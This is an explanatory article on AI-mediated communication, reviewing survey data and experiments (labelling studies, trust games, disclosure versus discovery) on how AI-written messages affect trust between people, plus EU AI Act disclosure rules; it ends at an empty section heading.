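# How AI intermediaries change trust and cooperation between people, and how to measure it

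## AI intermediaries, trust and cooperation

An AI intermediary is a system that suggests, rewrites, translates or generates what one person communicates to another, or that acts for that person in dealings with others. Examples include one-tap email replies, a chatbot that drafts an apology, a translation app used in a shop, and a software agent that negotiates the price of a used car. Most discussion of these tools concerns their direct benefits to the user, such as time saved or fewer mistakes, but they may also have second-order social effects, meaning changes in how people treat one another. For example, when AI cuts the time someone spends writing a letter from twenty minutes to two, the reader may become more or less willing to lend them money.

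Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 69% of US adults think AI will weaken the bonds between people, and 33% think it will weaken them a lot. These are expectations about AI in general. Measuring how a particular tool affects the people it connects requires experiments and field data, with outcomes defined more narrowly than "bonds".

### Four kinds of intermediary

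The usual definition of AI-mediated communication comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). It covers communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them, the sender, to reach some goal. The other person is the recipient. The definition includes a bot that talks to thousands of voters in a candidate's name, but not asking Siri or Alexa about the weather, because the assistant isn't communicating on another person's behalf. Hancock and colleagues also leave out newsfeeds, spam filters and friend suggestions, which affect who hears from whom, because including them would make the category too broad to guide research.

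Systems that fit the definition differ in the medium they work in, the goal they optimise for (such as seeming trustworthy or funny) and whom they serve. A purported lie detector for incoming speech, for example, would serve the recipient. Two further dimensions matter most for trust: how much the system changes the message and how much it does without the sender's supervision. Together, these two dimensions give a rough ranking of systems.

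Suggested replies have the least AI involvement. The user sees a few short answers to an incoming message and picks one, edits it or ignores them all. The system still has some influence, since the writer sees the suggested words and tone even without using them. Hancock and colleagues cite early research that found such suggestions overly positive, such as "sounds great!".

AI involvement in rewriting and drafting ranges from correcting a comma to composing a full letter from a one-line request. The sender still sets the purpose and can read the result before sending it.

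Machine translation adds little content of its own, but it ranks higher than that suggests because the system chooses every word the recipient reads, usually in a language the sender cannot check. The sender controls the meaning only as far as the translation is accurate.

Delegates, at the top of the ladder, are systems that make decisions for a person instead of advising them. The user gives a goal or instructions, and the delegate makes, accepts or refuses offers and answers the other side. Delegates stretch the 2020 definition a little, because an agent that picks an opening bid may never write a sentence. They still belong on the ladder because the other party is dealing with a person's wishes as a machine presents them.

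### How widely people use them

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on who asks and how. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, with 24% using them daily. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week alone. Use is unlikely to have grown that much in three months, so differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap. Figures for particular kinds of intermediary warrant the same caution.

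People still quote a figure from *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail* (Bullock, 2017), in which a Google engineer wrote that the suggested-reply feature drove 12% of mobile replies in Inbox, a separate Google email app. The figure is nine years old and never covered Gmail as a whole.

The use of AI for drafting is better documented. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 34% of US adults, and about half of those under 30, had used AI to write emails as of July 2025. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens in April 2026, put the figure for writing an email to someone at only 20%. The two polls used different panels and questions, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a decline. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* (2026) found that the share who never use AI to write had fallen from 60% in August 2025 to 51%, while the share who do so at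 least weekly had risen from 12% to 17%. Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 45% for personal messages, emails or social media posts, but only 10% of its respondents said they did not use AI in their personal lives, which suggests that the question went mainly to people who already used it.

Most of this drafting is closer to editing. Among Americans in YouGov's April poll who write with AI, 45% have used it to reword particular sentences and 22% to produce whole texts that they then edited and sent. Another 14% have sent whole texts unedited, which is roughly 6% of all adults. Usage logs show a similar pattern. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, which summarizes research by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), two-thirds of writing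 requests ask ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user supplied. The research itself, *How People Use ChatGPT*, finds that writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work and estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Writing was still one of the three leading uses in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

People resist using AI for translation less than for drafting. In the April poll, 26% had used AI to translate a text and 29% ruled it out, whereas 52% ruled out using it to write an email to someone. It is harder to tell how many people have let an AI bargain or answer for them, and none of the figures above measures this. In a separate survey, YouGov asked Americans which tasks they would be willing to let AI take on, in areas including personal finance and transportation, but their answers show willingness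 rather than use.

### Trusting a person through an AI

Suppose a tenant who is short of money wants to ask her landlord for two more weeks to pay the rent. She writes his language poorly, so she types some notes into a chatbot and sends him an edited version of its draft. This exchange involves two relations of trust. The tenant trusts the chatbot to put her case properly and not to promise anything she did not mean. The landlord, if he agrees to wait, trusts the tenant. He may have no opinion about the chatbot, or may not know she used one.

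Trust here means being willing to risk something on another person's conduct, and trustworthiness is whether that person honours the trust. For example, a landlord might risk two weeks' rent on a tenant. Much research examines whether people trust AI systems, but its results do not carry over to the landlord's decision, because he could think badly of chatbots and still trust the tenant.

People can react differently to a message and to its source. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people found arguments equally persuasive whether they were labelled as AI or human, but rated the AI as the less trustworthy source. An intermediary also complicates attribution, because people can credit or blame it, as well as the sender, for a message or its outcome. They do not always do so. Hancock and colleagues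 mention earlier work in which readers still held writers, rather than the spellchecker, responsible for spelling errors.

The two kinds of trust are harder to separate with delegates. If the tenant's agent promises payment by the fifteenth, the landlord has to judge both whether the promise was the tenant's and whether she will keep it.

### Actual, believed and disclosed use

The tenant's message also shows why "the sender used AI" is too loose a description for an experiment. In actual use, the chatbot wrote a full draft from her notes, and she cut two sentences and changed the date. She disclosed less than that, writing only "spelling checked with AI" at the foot of the message. The landlord finds the phrasing stiff, does not believe the footnote and concludes that a machine wrote the whole thing and she never read it, so the believed use exceeds the actual use. His decision about the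 rent depends on what he believes and on the message's wording, and actual use can affect him only through that wording.

Such gaps are probably common. In YouGov's April poll, 25% of Americans said they could always or usually tell text written by a person from text written by AI, 28% said they rarely or never could, and 20% were not sure. These self-assessments may not be accurate. Disclosure is also inconsistent. In a separate YouGov survey, 11% of Americans admitted to having submitted AI-produced work as their own, and 9% said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or relative.

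Researchers can separately vary whether a writer uses AI, whether readers learn of it, and whether the writer expects them to. In experiments by Khadpe and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including those shown without a label, so the conditions differed only in disclosure. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025), Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues randomly gave some writers an AI writing tool and separately varied whether readers learned of it. Their second experiment also varied whether writers expected readers to learn of it, which matters because people who expect disclosure may write differently.

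Even then, random assignment determines only who has access to the tool, and writers decide how much to use it. Purcell and colleagues let writers accept all, some or none of the suggested text, and most accepted either very little or nearly all of it. An average over everyone who had the tool therefore combines two rather different ways of writing.

Results depend partly on what a study varies. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of the field, found that studies with labels and imagined scenarios tend to show lower trust in the sender, while some studies of live conversations with AI suggestions show more cooperation.

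### Putting a number on trust

The trust game is a standard experiment in behavioural economics that measures trust between strangers. Player A starts with 10 points and may send any number of them to player B. The experimenter triples whatever A sends. B then decides how many points to return, and may return none.

Suppose A starts with 10 points and sends 5, which are tripled, so B receives 15 and returns 7. A finishes with 5 + 7 = 12 points and B with 8. A's trust is measured by the amount sent, 5 out of a possible 10, and B's trustworthiness by the share returned, 7 out of 15, or about 47%. Together they now have 20 points instead of the original 10, and would have 30 if A had sent everything. The gain exists only because A took a risk. If A expects B to keep everything, A does best to send nothing, which leaves A with 10 points and B with none.

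If A sends *s* points and B returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, A ends with 10 − *s* + 3*rs* points. A therefore gains from sending points if *r* is above one third, breaks even at one third, and loses below it.

To study intermediaries, experimenters add a message. In Purcell and colleagues' version, B first writes to A, with or without AI help, to encourage A to send more points. Each point is worth 10 cents at the end.

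The prisoner's dilemma measures cooperation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Because neither sees the other's choice first, the game does not separate trust from trustworthiness. A player may cooperate because they expect the other to, or because they don't want to take advantage of the other. Repeated rounds with the same partner also show whether cooperation continues after one player defects.

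### Behaviour and ratings

An easier method is to ask people how much they trust their partner. Purcell and colleagues distinguish judgments of a partner's lasting qualities (competence, benevolence, integrity), a stated willingness to be vulnerable to that partner, and behavioural trust, which means giving something up and putting it at risk. Ratings measure the first two, and the number of points A sends measures the third.

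Ratings suit situations that a laboratory can't stage with real stakes, such as a letter of condolence, and they can bring out people's reasons. But respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and those who have just read an AI label may guess what the study is about and give the answer that seems proper. Behaviour in a game is harder to fake because it costs money, but it can reflect motives other than trust. A may send 5 points out of generosity or a taste for gambling. Random assignment deals with much of this problem. If two groups of players differ only in whether their partners had an AI tool, these motives should be about equal in both groups, so a difference in the points sent reflects the tool. Even so, results from a single exchange between strangers, for a dollar or so, may not apply to a friendship or a tenancy. Purcell and colleagues confine their own conclusions mainly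 to one-shot, transactional dealings.

### When more trust is worse

The amount of trust an intermediary produces is a poor measure of how good it is, as a simple trust game example shows. Suppose half of all B players are reliable and return half of what they receive, while the other half are cheats and return nothing. When people write their own messages, and the messages reveal who is reliable, A sends 10 points to each reliable player and nothing to the cheats. When an AI makes every message equally warm and convincing, A can't tell the two groups apart and sends 8 points to everybody.

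| Average result | Messages reveal who is reliable | All messages equally convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Points A sends | 5 | 8 |
| Points A ends with | 12.5 | 8 |
| Points a reliable B ends with | 15 | 12 |
| Points a cheat ends with | 0 | 24 |
| Points per pair | 20 | 26 |

By the usual measure, trust has risen by more than half, and the total number of points has also grown. But A now ends up with fewer than the original 10 points, and reliable partners lose too, while the cheats gain at their expense. If A kept playing, A would learn to send nothing, and reliable partners would then lose everything they had gained from being trusted.

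AI intermediaries can weaken the match between trust and trustworthiness. A message helps its recipient decide whom to trust only if reliable and unreliable people tend to write different ones. Hancock and colleagues suggested that language might lose this diagnostic value once recipients understood that AI was shaping it. An intermediary could also improve the match. For example, a tenant who can reliably pay the rent may sound evasive in a language she barely writes, and a decent translation would help the landlord judge her accurately. In that case, a rise in trust is a real gain.

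The average number of points sent is not enough to tell these cases apart. An experiment also has to record what B returns and check, both with and without the tool, whether A sent more to the partners who returned more than a third.

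## Experiments that label a message as written with AI

In a labelling experiment, everyone reads the same message, but some readers are also told that AI helped write it. All of them then judge the sender. Because the words are identical, any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from readers' beliefs about how the message was written. Much of what researchers know about recipients comes from this design, which is easy to run because it needs neither a working AI tool nor a real sender. However, because the text is fixed, the experiment cannot measure the benefit when AI improves a message, such as by turning a clumsy apology into a good one.

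### Airbnb hosts and the replicant effect

The design was in use well before ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *How the Perception that Profile Text Was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, ran three experiments on whether people find Airbnb hosts less trustworthy when they believe that AI wrote the hosts' profiles. They did, but only under one condition. Participants mistrusted hosts with AI-labelled profiles, or with profiles they suspected AI had written, only when they thought the set in front of them mixed AI-written and human-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect. (Replicants are the artificial people who pass for human in the film *Blade Runner*.)

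One possible explanation for the condition is that a label distinguishes between senders only when some of them write without AI. If Airbnb used AI to write every host's profile, a guest would learn nothing about a particular host from the label, because no host would have had a choice. Once some hosts write their own, the label identifies those who didn't. This explanation goes beyond what the three experiments establish. If it is right, the penalty depends on the comparison with other senders and should shrink as AI use becomes nearly universal. About half of Americans told YouGov in 2026 that they never use AI to write, so most readers still encounter the kind of mixture in which the effect appeared.

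### Apologies and blame

Hosts want to seem welcoming, and so do the senders in most of the later studies, which used greetings, invitations, thanks, condolences and apologies. Those studies kept finding that an AI label made the sender seem less warm. Khadpe and colleagues saw that friendly messages could not distinguish between two explanations. Readers might count AI use against the sender, reasoning that only a cold person would use AI to write an apology. Or they might treat the message as weaker evidence about the sender, so that the apology still counts in the sender's favour but for less. The two explanations predict different results for unpleasant messages. An AI-assisted reproach should make its sender look even worse if AI use counts against people, but should do the sender less harm if AI use only weakens the evidence.

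In the first of their two studies, 119 participants imagined running a neighbourhood group with a friend called John. One of the two organises a fair with the other's advice, and at the next meeting people harshly criticise the parts that came from the adviser. John then texts the participant, either to apologise for his suggestions (if the participant organised the fair) or to blame the participant for theirs (if John did). About half the participants also saw a line under the text saying "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

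Participants then answered two questions on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). Would a warm person ever communicate the way John did? Would a cold person? If the answers are *w* and *c*, the signal validity of the message for warmth is

*V* = *w* / (*w* + *c*)

If a reader rates the apology 8 for warm people and 3 for cold people, *V* = 8/11, or about 0.73, and the message points towards warmth. Scores below 0.5 point towards coldness. Ratings of 6 and 6 give *V* = 0.5, which means the message doesn't help the reader distinguish warm people from cold ones. Ratings of 2 and 2 also give 0.5, because *V* depends on the ratio of the two ratings, not on how common the message is. If the ratings were true probabilities, and the reader initially thought John was equally likely to be warm or cold, *V* would be the probability that he is warm after reading the message, according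 to Bayes' rule. Khadpe and colleagues call a message diagnostic when it moves the reader's estimate of the sender's character away from the middle.

Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 on average and the blame scored 0.39. With a label, both scored 0.50. These averages suggest that readers learned nothing about John from a labeled message, but only the fall for apologies was statistically clear. With about 30 people in each group, a gap as large as the one for blame would turn up about one time in five even if the label did nothing (*p* = 0.21). A test of whether the label affects apologies and blame differently gave a strong result, but it would have done so too if the label had lowered scores for apologies and left blame unchanged.

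The second study, with 280 new participants, added a message of thanks and a brag. This time readers rated John's warmth directly, scoring eight traits from 1 to 7.

| Message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Both drops are large, and both rises are small enough to be due to chance. The groups were small, but a drop like the one for thanks is still very unlikely for the brag or the blame. Given the spread of the ratings, a 95% interval for the label's effect runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.8 for the brag and from −0.4 to +0.7 for the blame. So labeling a message as written with AI does not always make the sender seem less warm.

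The second study is a weak test of the separate claim that a label makes a hostile message hurt less. Without a label, the brag and the blame both scored 4.08 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so neither made John look cold. A label that pulls judgments towards the middle could hardly have changed those scores. John's blame was also mild. He said he was upset, had trusted the participant's suggestions and was now worried. A vicious message would have left more room for a label to soften judgments of him.

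The label also lowered John's average competence rating across the four messages, from 4.70 to 4.09, with no clear sign that the type of message mattered. Most readers seem to have concluded that he writes badly but means well. Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 people who had seen a label why John had used AI, and assigned a total of 145 tags to their replies. The most common tag, used 73 times, was that he needed help finding the words. Another 30 tags were for the delicate subject, 22 for a lack of time, 11 for laziness, and only 9 for disregard for the person he was writing to.

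*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. If labels simply made every message less informative, hostile messages should lose as much credibility as kind ones. They may lose less because people have obvious reasons to fake gratitude and few to fake contempt, so a reader who learns that a machine wrote an insult may still assume that the sender meant it. Khadpe and colleagues describe AI assistance as a social buffer that absorbs some of the damage when a conversation goes badly. If the Michigan pattern holds up, AI assistance offers less protection than they suggest, while kind messages still lose credibility.

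### How much help, and with what

A label that attributes "parts of this message" to AI leaves the amount of AI help unclear, and studies that vary that amount differ on where the penalty starts. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on why AI-written apologies seem less sincere, describes three experiments that Glikson and Asscher published in 2023 about apologies in a multilingual workplace. Apologies written with AI seemed less authentic and earned less forgiveness, and being open about the AI did not repair the damage. But when the apologiser had used only one AI function among several, no clear penalty appeared. Glikson and Asscher attributed this to the final wording staying close to what the person had meant to say.

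Other experiments find a penalty even for partial AI help. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 participants assess communication by a person alone, by a person with AI assistance and by AI alone, and participants rated both versions involving AI lower. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and co-workers had 1,158 American professionals read an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The email came from either the participant or a supervisor, with AI help that ranged from low to high. PsyPost reported the study under the headline *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*.

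The purpose of the text probably matters as much as the share of it that AI wrote. An article from the University of Guelph describes work by Claessens in which participants judged writers who took ideas and feedback from AI, didn't copy its wording and disclosed its use. For love letters, wedding vows and apology notes, participants rated even these writers as less moral, less warm and less authentic than writers who used no AI. There was no such penalty for computer code and dinner recipes. News seems to be more like recipes in this respect. Lee cites a review of 47 studies of AI authorship labels and disclosure in journalism, in which the ten studies that isolated disclosure showed no consistent loss of trust. Readers mainly want a recipe to work and a news story to be true, but much of what they want to know from an apology is how much trouble the writer took.

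### Suspicion that carries over

The replicant effect concerned profiles that people saw side by side. Cao and Li, writing in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026, asked what happens to messages that arrive later. They ran two preregistered experiments, fixing their analysis plan before collecting data. Lee reports that the participants were mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24 who played the part of a teacher. In one experiment, 546 participants read an apology from a student on a learning platform, and in the other, 561 read a thank-you letter. The message carried a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or none.

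Signs of AI made the messages seem less sincere, and clear signs did so more than ambiguous ones. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.138 for apologies and 0.089 for thanks, where a common rule of thumb calls 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the signs account for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors in the design. The ambiguous condition improves on earlier work because a hint of AI is closer than a printed label to what people see in their inboxes.

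The more troubling result concerned the next message, which bore no sign of AI. Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of this message than others were. Their suspicion lowered its perceived sincerity and, in the thank-you experiment, their intention to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this the sequential replicant effect. It would be a spillover, an effect of AI on people who have not used it, since the sender who seems less sincere may have written every word.

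On Lee's account, though, the suspicion was linked to the video, which participants may have taken as a cue to be doubtful. To test whether receiving AI messages raises suspicion by itself, an experimenter would show nobody the video and compare people whose first message carried a sign of AI with people whose first message did not. The results with the video do show that suspicion is easy to raise, which is useful to know while AI is constantly in the news.

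### Readers who hear nothing about AI

Readers hardly suspect AI when nobody mentions it. The main evidence comes from *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025). In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had drafted all four. Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, a second that Alex had generated all of it with AI and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI, as in ordinary life.

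Readers rated Alex on ten traits, from friendly to diligent, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a standardised score with an average of about zero. Alex scored 0.39 among readers who knew Alex had written the email and −0.94 among those who knew AI had written it, a very large gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the email gave Alex 0.43, about the same as those who knew Alex had written it. Telling readers that AI might have been used lowered the score only to 0.13.

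These scores allow an estimate of how strongly readers suspected AI. Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader averages the two known impressions, weighted by the probability *p* that AI wrote the message:

0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

This gives *p* = 0.26/1.33, or just under 20%. The same calculation for readers who were told nothing gives a figure slightly below zero, so they behaved as if there were no chance that AI had been used. The 20% may understate how much readers privately suspected AI, because those who think it worse to accuse an honest writer than to be fooled would give Alex the benefit of the doubt in their ratings.

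Zhu and Molnar call these impressions "overly positive", which is harder to establish. They point out that 45.7% of their participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks, while participants guessed that only 42.4% of Americans had ever done so. But people who take paid surveys online are not a cross-section of Americans. In the AP-NORC poll eight months later, 34% of US adults had used AI to write emails, so the guess may not have been low. The share of messages that AI wrote from start to finish must also be much smaller than the share of people who used AI once in a fortnight, so a reader who guesses that AI wrote 20% of messages entirely may well be too suspicious.

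Readers' failure to suspect AI use unprompted doesn't depend on that argument, and it seems to have lasted. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes a second experiment, run seven months after the first, which tested whether growing familiarity with chatbots had made readers warier. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar reports on both experiments, with more than 1,300 participants, and concludes that most people, including those who write with AI themselves, don't consider that a message might be AI-written.

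### Telling people, or being found out

A sender who knows all this has a reason to hide their AI use, but they risk being found out. Schilke and Reimann, of the University of Arizona, compared disclosure with discovery in 13 experiments on AI use at work. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. According to Lee, people who disclosed their own AI use lost others' trust, and people exposed by someone else lost the most. The loss was smaller among participants who thought well of technology.

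Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing AI use lowers trust by one unit, being found out lowers it by three, and undetected use doesn't lower it at all. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. In general, the threshold is the trust lost through disclosure divided by the trust lost through exposure. For a single email to a stranger who suspects nothing, the chance of exposure is probably far below the threshold. For a colleague who will read hundreds of messages over several years, the chance of exposure grows with each message, and one discovery may reduce trust in the earlier messages as well as the current one.

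Participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues said that disclosure was important but gave lower ratings to texts that disclosed AI use, a conflict the researchers call the disclosure paradox. However, Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports on experiments in which people viewed open use of AI more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly.

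The two results can both be right because the comparisons differ. In the usual labelling experiment, each participant sees only one version of a message. The unlabelled version looks like something a person wrote alone, so the experiment compares disclosed AI use with apparent human authorship, and participants judge the labelled message less favourably. They see the unlabelled message as concealing AI use only when they are shown both options. Real recipients nearly always see just the message they got, and don't think of other senders as having chosen not to disclose.

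The same research found that people expect others to use these tools more than they would themselves. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, warned that such misperceptions can become self-fulfilling when individuals and regulators act on them. Readers can hold this expectation and still suspect nothing when a particular email arrives from Alex, because a general belief about what other people do need not come to mind at that moment.

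### Imagined senders and missing labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining that they have received a message. They have to judge the sender from that message and a paragraph of background. In life, the reader usually has years of other evidence about the sender, so an AI label should matter less. Suppose that an unlabelled apology is three times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one (a signal validity of 0.75), and that a label cancels the difference. A reader who starts at even odds that a stranger is warm goes to 75% without the label and stays at 50% with it. A reader who is already 95% sure that a friend is warm goes to about 98% without the label and stays at 95% with it. The label lowers the reader's estimate by 25 points for the stranger and about 3 for the friend.

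The sum covers only what readers infer about character, but a close friend can also take offence. One reader who had learned that AI wrote Alex's thank-you note said they would be "very upset and hurt". Molnar told PsyPost that handing over deeply personal communication to AI may feel like a betrayal. So between friends, a label could matter less for judgements of character but cause more offence, and scenarios with invented friends cannot show which effect is larger.

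Ratings also don't show how people will act, and Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that their studies could not test whether anyone would act differently towards John. A reader who rates him as less warm might still help with his next fair. Trust games can test whether labels change what people do when money is at stake.

The label may be the least realistic part of these experiments. Experimenters tell recipients exactly how AI was used, which real senders almost never do, and sometimes the use they describe is rare. In the harshest condition, Alex's email was written entirely by AI and left unedited, but in YouGov's April 2026 poll only 14% of Americans who write with AI had ever sent a whole text that way. The gap of 1.7 standard deviations is therefore a fair estimate of the effect when a recipient knows for certain that AI wrote the whole message and the sender didn't edit it. For the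 ordinary case, in which AI rewords a paragraph and nobody mentions it, the best estimate from the same experiment is that the recipient's opinion of the sender does not change.

### What EU rules require

European Union law mostly does not require labels on messages written with AI. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations and professionals who use AI to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties fall on "deployers", a term that excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a tenant who has a chatbot draft her letter to the landlord need not tell him. A manager who emails AI-written congratulations to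 a team is acting professionally, but Article 50 does not require a label because the email is not published to inform the public.

The companies that make the tools have a separate duty to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as AI output. The landlord would not see this mark. The duty does not cover tools that assist with standard editing or that leave the user's text substantially unaltered, which probably exempts much everyday rewording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving makers of generators already on the market more time to comply.

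The part of Article 50 closest to personal messages covers systems that deal with people directly. Providers must design such a system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The landlord should therefore learn that he is dealing with an AI if the tenant's software agent writes to him and answers his replies by itself, but he need not be told if she reads the agent's draft and sends it herself.

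## Trust games played after reading an AI-assisted message

Labelling experiments don't measure how a writing tool changes the words of a message. To measure this, experimenters let some people write with AI, show the messages to strangers, and ask the strangers to risk money on the writers. Of the three teams that have done this with real payments, two found that AI help left trust roughly unchanged, and one found that it raised trust.

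### Ready-made promises

Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, paid 1,082 people in the UK to play a simplified trust game that Charness and Dufwenberg devised in 2006. Player A chooses IN or OUT. If A chooses OUT, each player gets £1.25. If A chooses IN, player B can either keep £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B £2.50, and gives A £3 unless the die comes up 1, in which case A gets nothing. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the money or rolled a 1. Choosing IN measures trust, and rolling measures trustworthiness.

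If B rolls, A wins £3 five times in six, or £2.50 on average. IN therefore beats the safe £1.25 whenever more than half of B players roll. (The instructions in the paper's appendix put A's prize at £2.50 instead of £3, which would move the threshold to 60%.)

Some pairs played without messages. In others, B could write anything to A before A decided. In the rest, B could either write a message or send one of five promises written by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, such as "Trust me, choose IN and I'll ROLL. You have my word on this." To choose the five, Bogliacino and colleagues had asked 99 other people to sort messages into human-written and AI-written. These judges got 3.2 out of 6 right on average, no better than guessing, and at least half of the people who saw each chosen promise thought a human had written it. In the pairs where B could send an AI-written promise, A knew this and knew that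 at most half of an earlier sample had recognized the promises as AI-written, but did not know whether B had sent one.

| | No messages | Human messages only | AI promises available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose IN (trust) | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| B rolled (trustworthiness) | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| B made a promise | n/a | 56% | 82% |
| A chose IN and B rolled | 19% | 39% | 42% |

Human messages clearly raised trust compared with no messages. When AI promises were available, trust was 51%, which falls between the rates with no messages and with human messages (56%) and was not statistically distinguishable from either. With about 180 pairs in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between AI promises and human messages runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 5. Trustworthiness was ten points higher with AI promises than with human messages, a difference that only just reaches the usual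 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.050).

### More promises, less faith in them

The similar trust rates hide two changes in opposite directions. Overall trust is an average over A players who received a promise and A players who didn't. If *p* is the share of B players who promise, *t*₁ the trust rate after a promise and *t*₀ the trust rate without one, then

trust = *p* × *t*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *t*₀

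Human messages only: 0.56 × 0.62 + 0.44 × 0.49 = 0.56

AI promises available: 0.82 × 0.57 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.52

The one-point difference from the observed 51% is due to rounding. If A players had trusted promises and other messages at the human rates, the extra promises would have raised trust by 0.26 × 0.13, or about 3 points. But A players trusted each promise a little less, which lowered trust by 0.82 × 0.05, or about 4 points. They also trusted people who made no promise much less, which lowered it by 0.18 × 0.22, or another 4 points. Overall, trust fell by about 5 points.

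Bogliacino and colleagues do this calculation in a different order and attribute 7.6 points to the extra promises. They weight each extra promise by the gap in trust between messages with and without a promise when AI was available (57% against 27%). The gap for human messages was smaller (62% against 49%). Either choice is defensible, and both give the same total. The order matters more for trustworthiness, where the extra promises account for about 4 of the 10 points with their method and about 8 with the other.

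The 27% figure comes almost entirely from cases where B sent no message. Based on the paper's percentages, 129 of the 181 B players who could use AI sent a ChatGPT promise, 19 wrote their own promise, 32 sent nothing and one advised A to choose OUT. Where only human messages were possible, eight people sent nothing, and most of those who made no promise still wrote something. About 15% of all messages in that group advised A to choose OUT, which Bogliacino and colleagues had not seen in earlier experiments of this kind. So the drop from 49% to 27% is mostly a difference between people who wrote something noncommittal and people who wrote nothing.

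A players trusted nine of the 32 silent players, or 28%. When a reassuring promise is one click away, an A player may take silence as a decision not to promise. If so, the tool has a spillover effect, because it reduces trust in people who chose not to use it. The sample is too small to be confident of this. The 95% interval for the 28% runs from about 16% to 45%, which includes the 42% of A players who chose IN when nobody could send a message.

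The evidence that A players discounted the promises themselves is also weak. A fall from 62% to 57% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. A players also estimated what percentage of B players would roll. Those who had received a promise estimated 63% with human messages and 57% with AI available, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence on whether B players kept their promises is clearer. They kept 78% of the ChatGPT promises, 79% of the promises they wrote themselves when AI was available, and 79% of the promises made when it wasn't. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected less trustworthy people to use ChatGPT for false promises, so as to feel less guilty about breaking them, but found no sign of this. Many people who would otherwise have made no promise evidently picked one from the list, yet the rate of promise-keeping did not fall. The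 simplest explanation is that picking a promise from a list commits people about as strongly as writing one.

It is less certain that these results are due to AI. A list of five ready-made promises makes promising easier whoever wrote them, and the experiment had no group that chose from five human-written promises. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) cites earlier trust games in which free-form messages raised cooperation much more than prewritten ones with the same literal meaning. So if people trusted the ChatGPT promises less, part of the reason may be that the promises were prewritten.

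Effort could be part of the reason. In Bradley's own trust game, with 204 online workers, senders could send only one message, "I will choose Left", which was a promise to share the money. To send it, they had to set 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 on-screen sliders to target values, and 20 sliders took about a minute. Among promises that required at least one slider, recipients more often trusted those that required more. Senders kept high-effort and low-effort promises at similar rates, and recipients, when asked, did not expect a difference. Recipients seem to have rewarded the effort itself, though a follow-up experiment designed to test this was inconclusive. If they did, a tool that removes the effort could reduce a recipient's trust without making the sender any less honest, provided the recipient knows about the tool.

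### Predictive text and writing time

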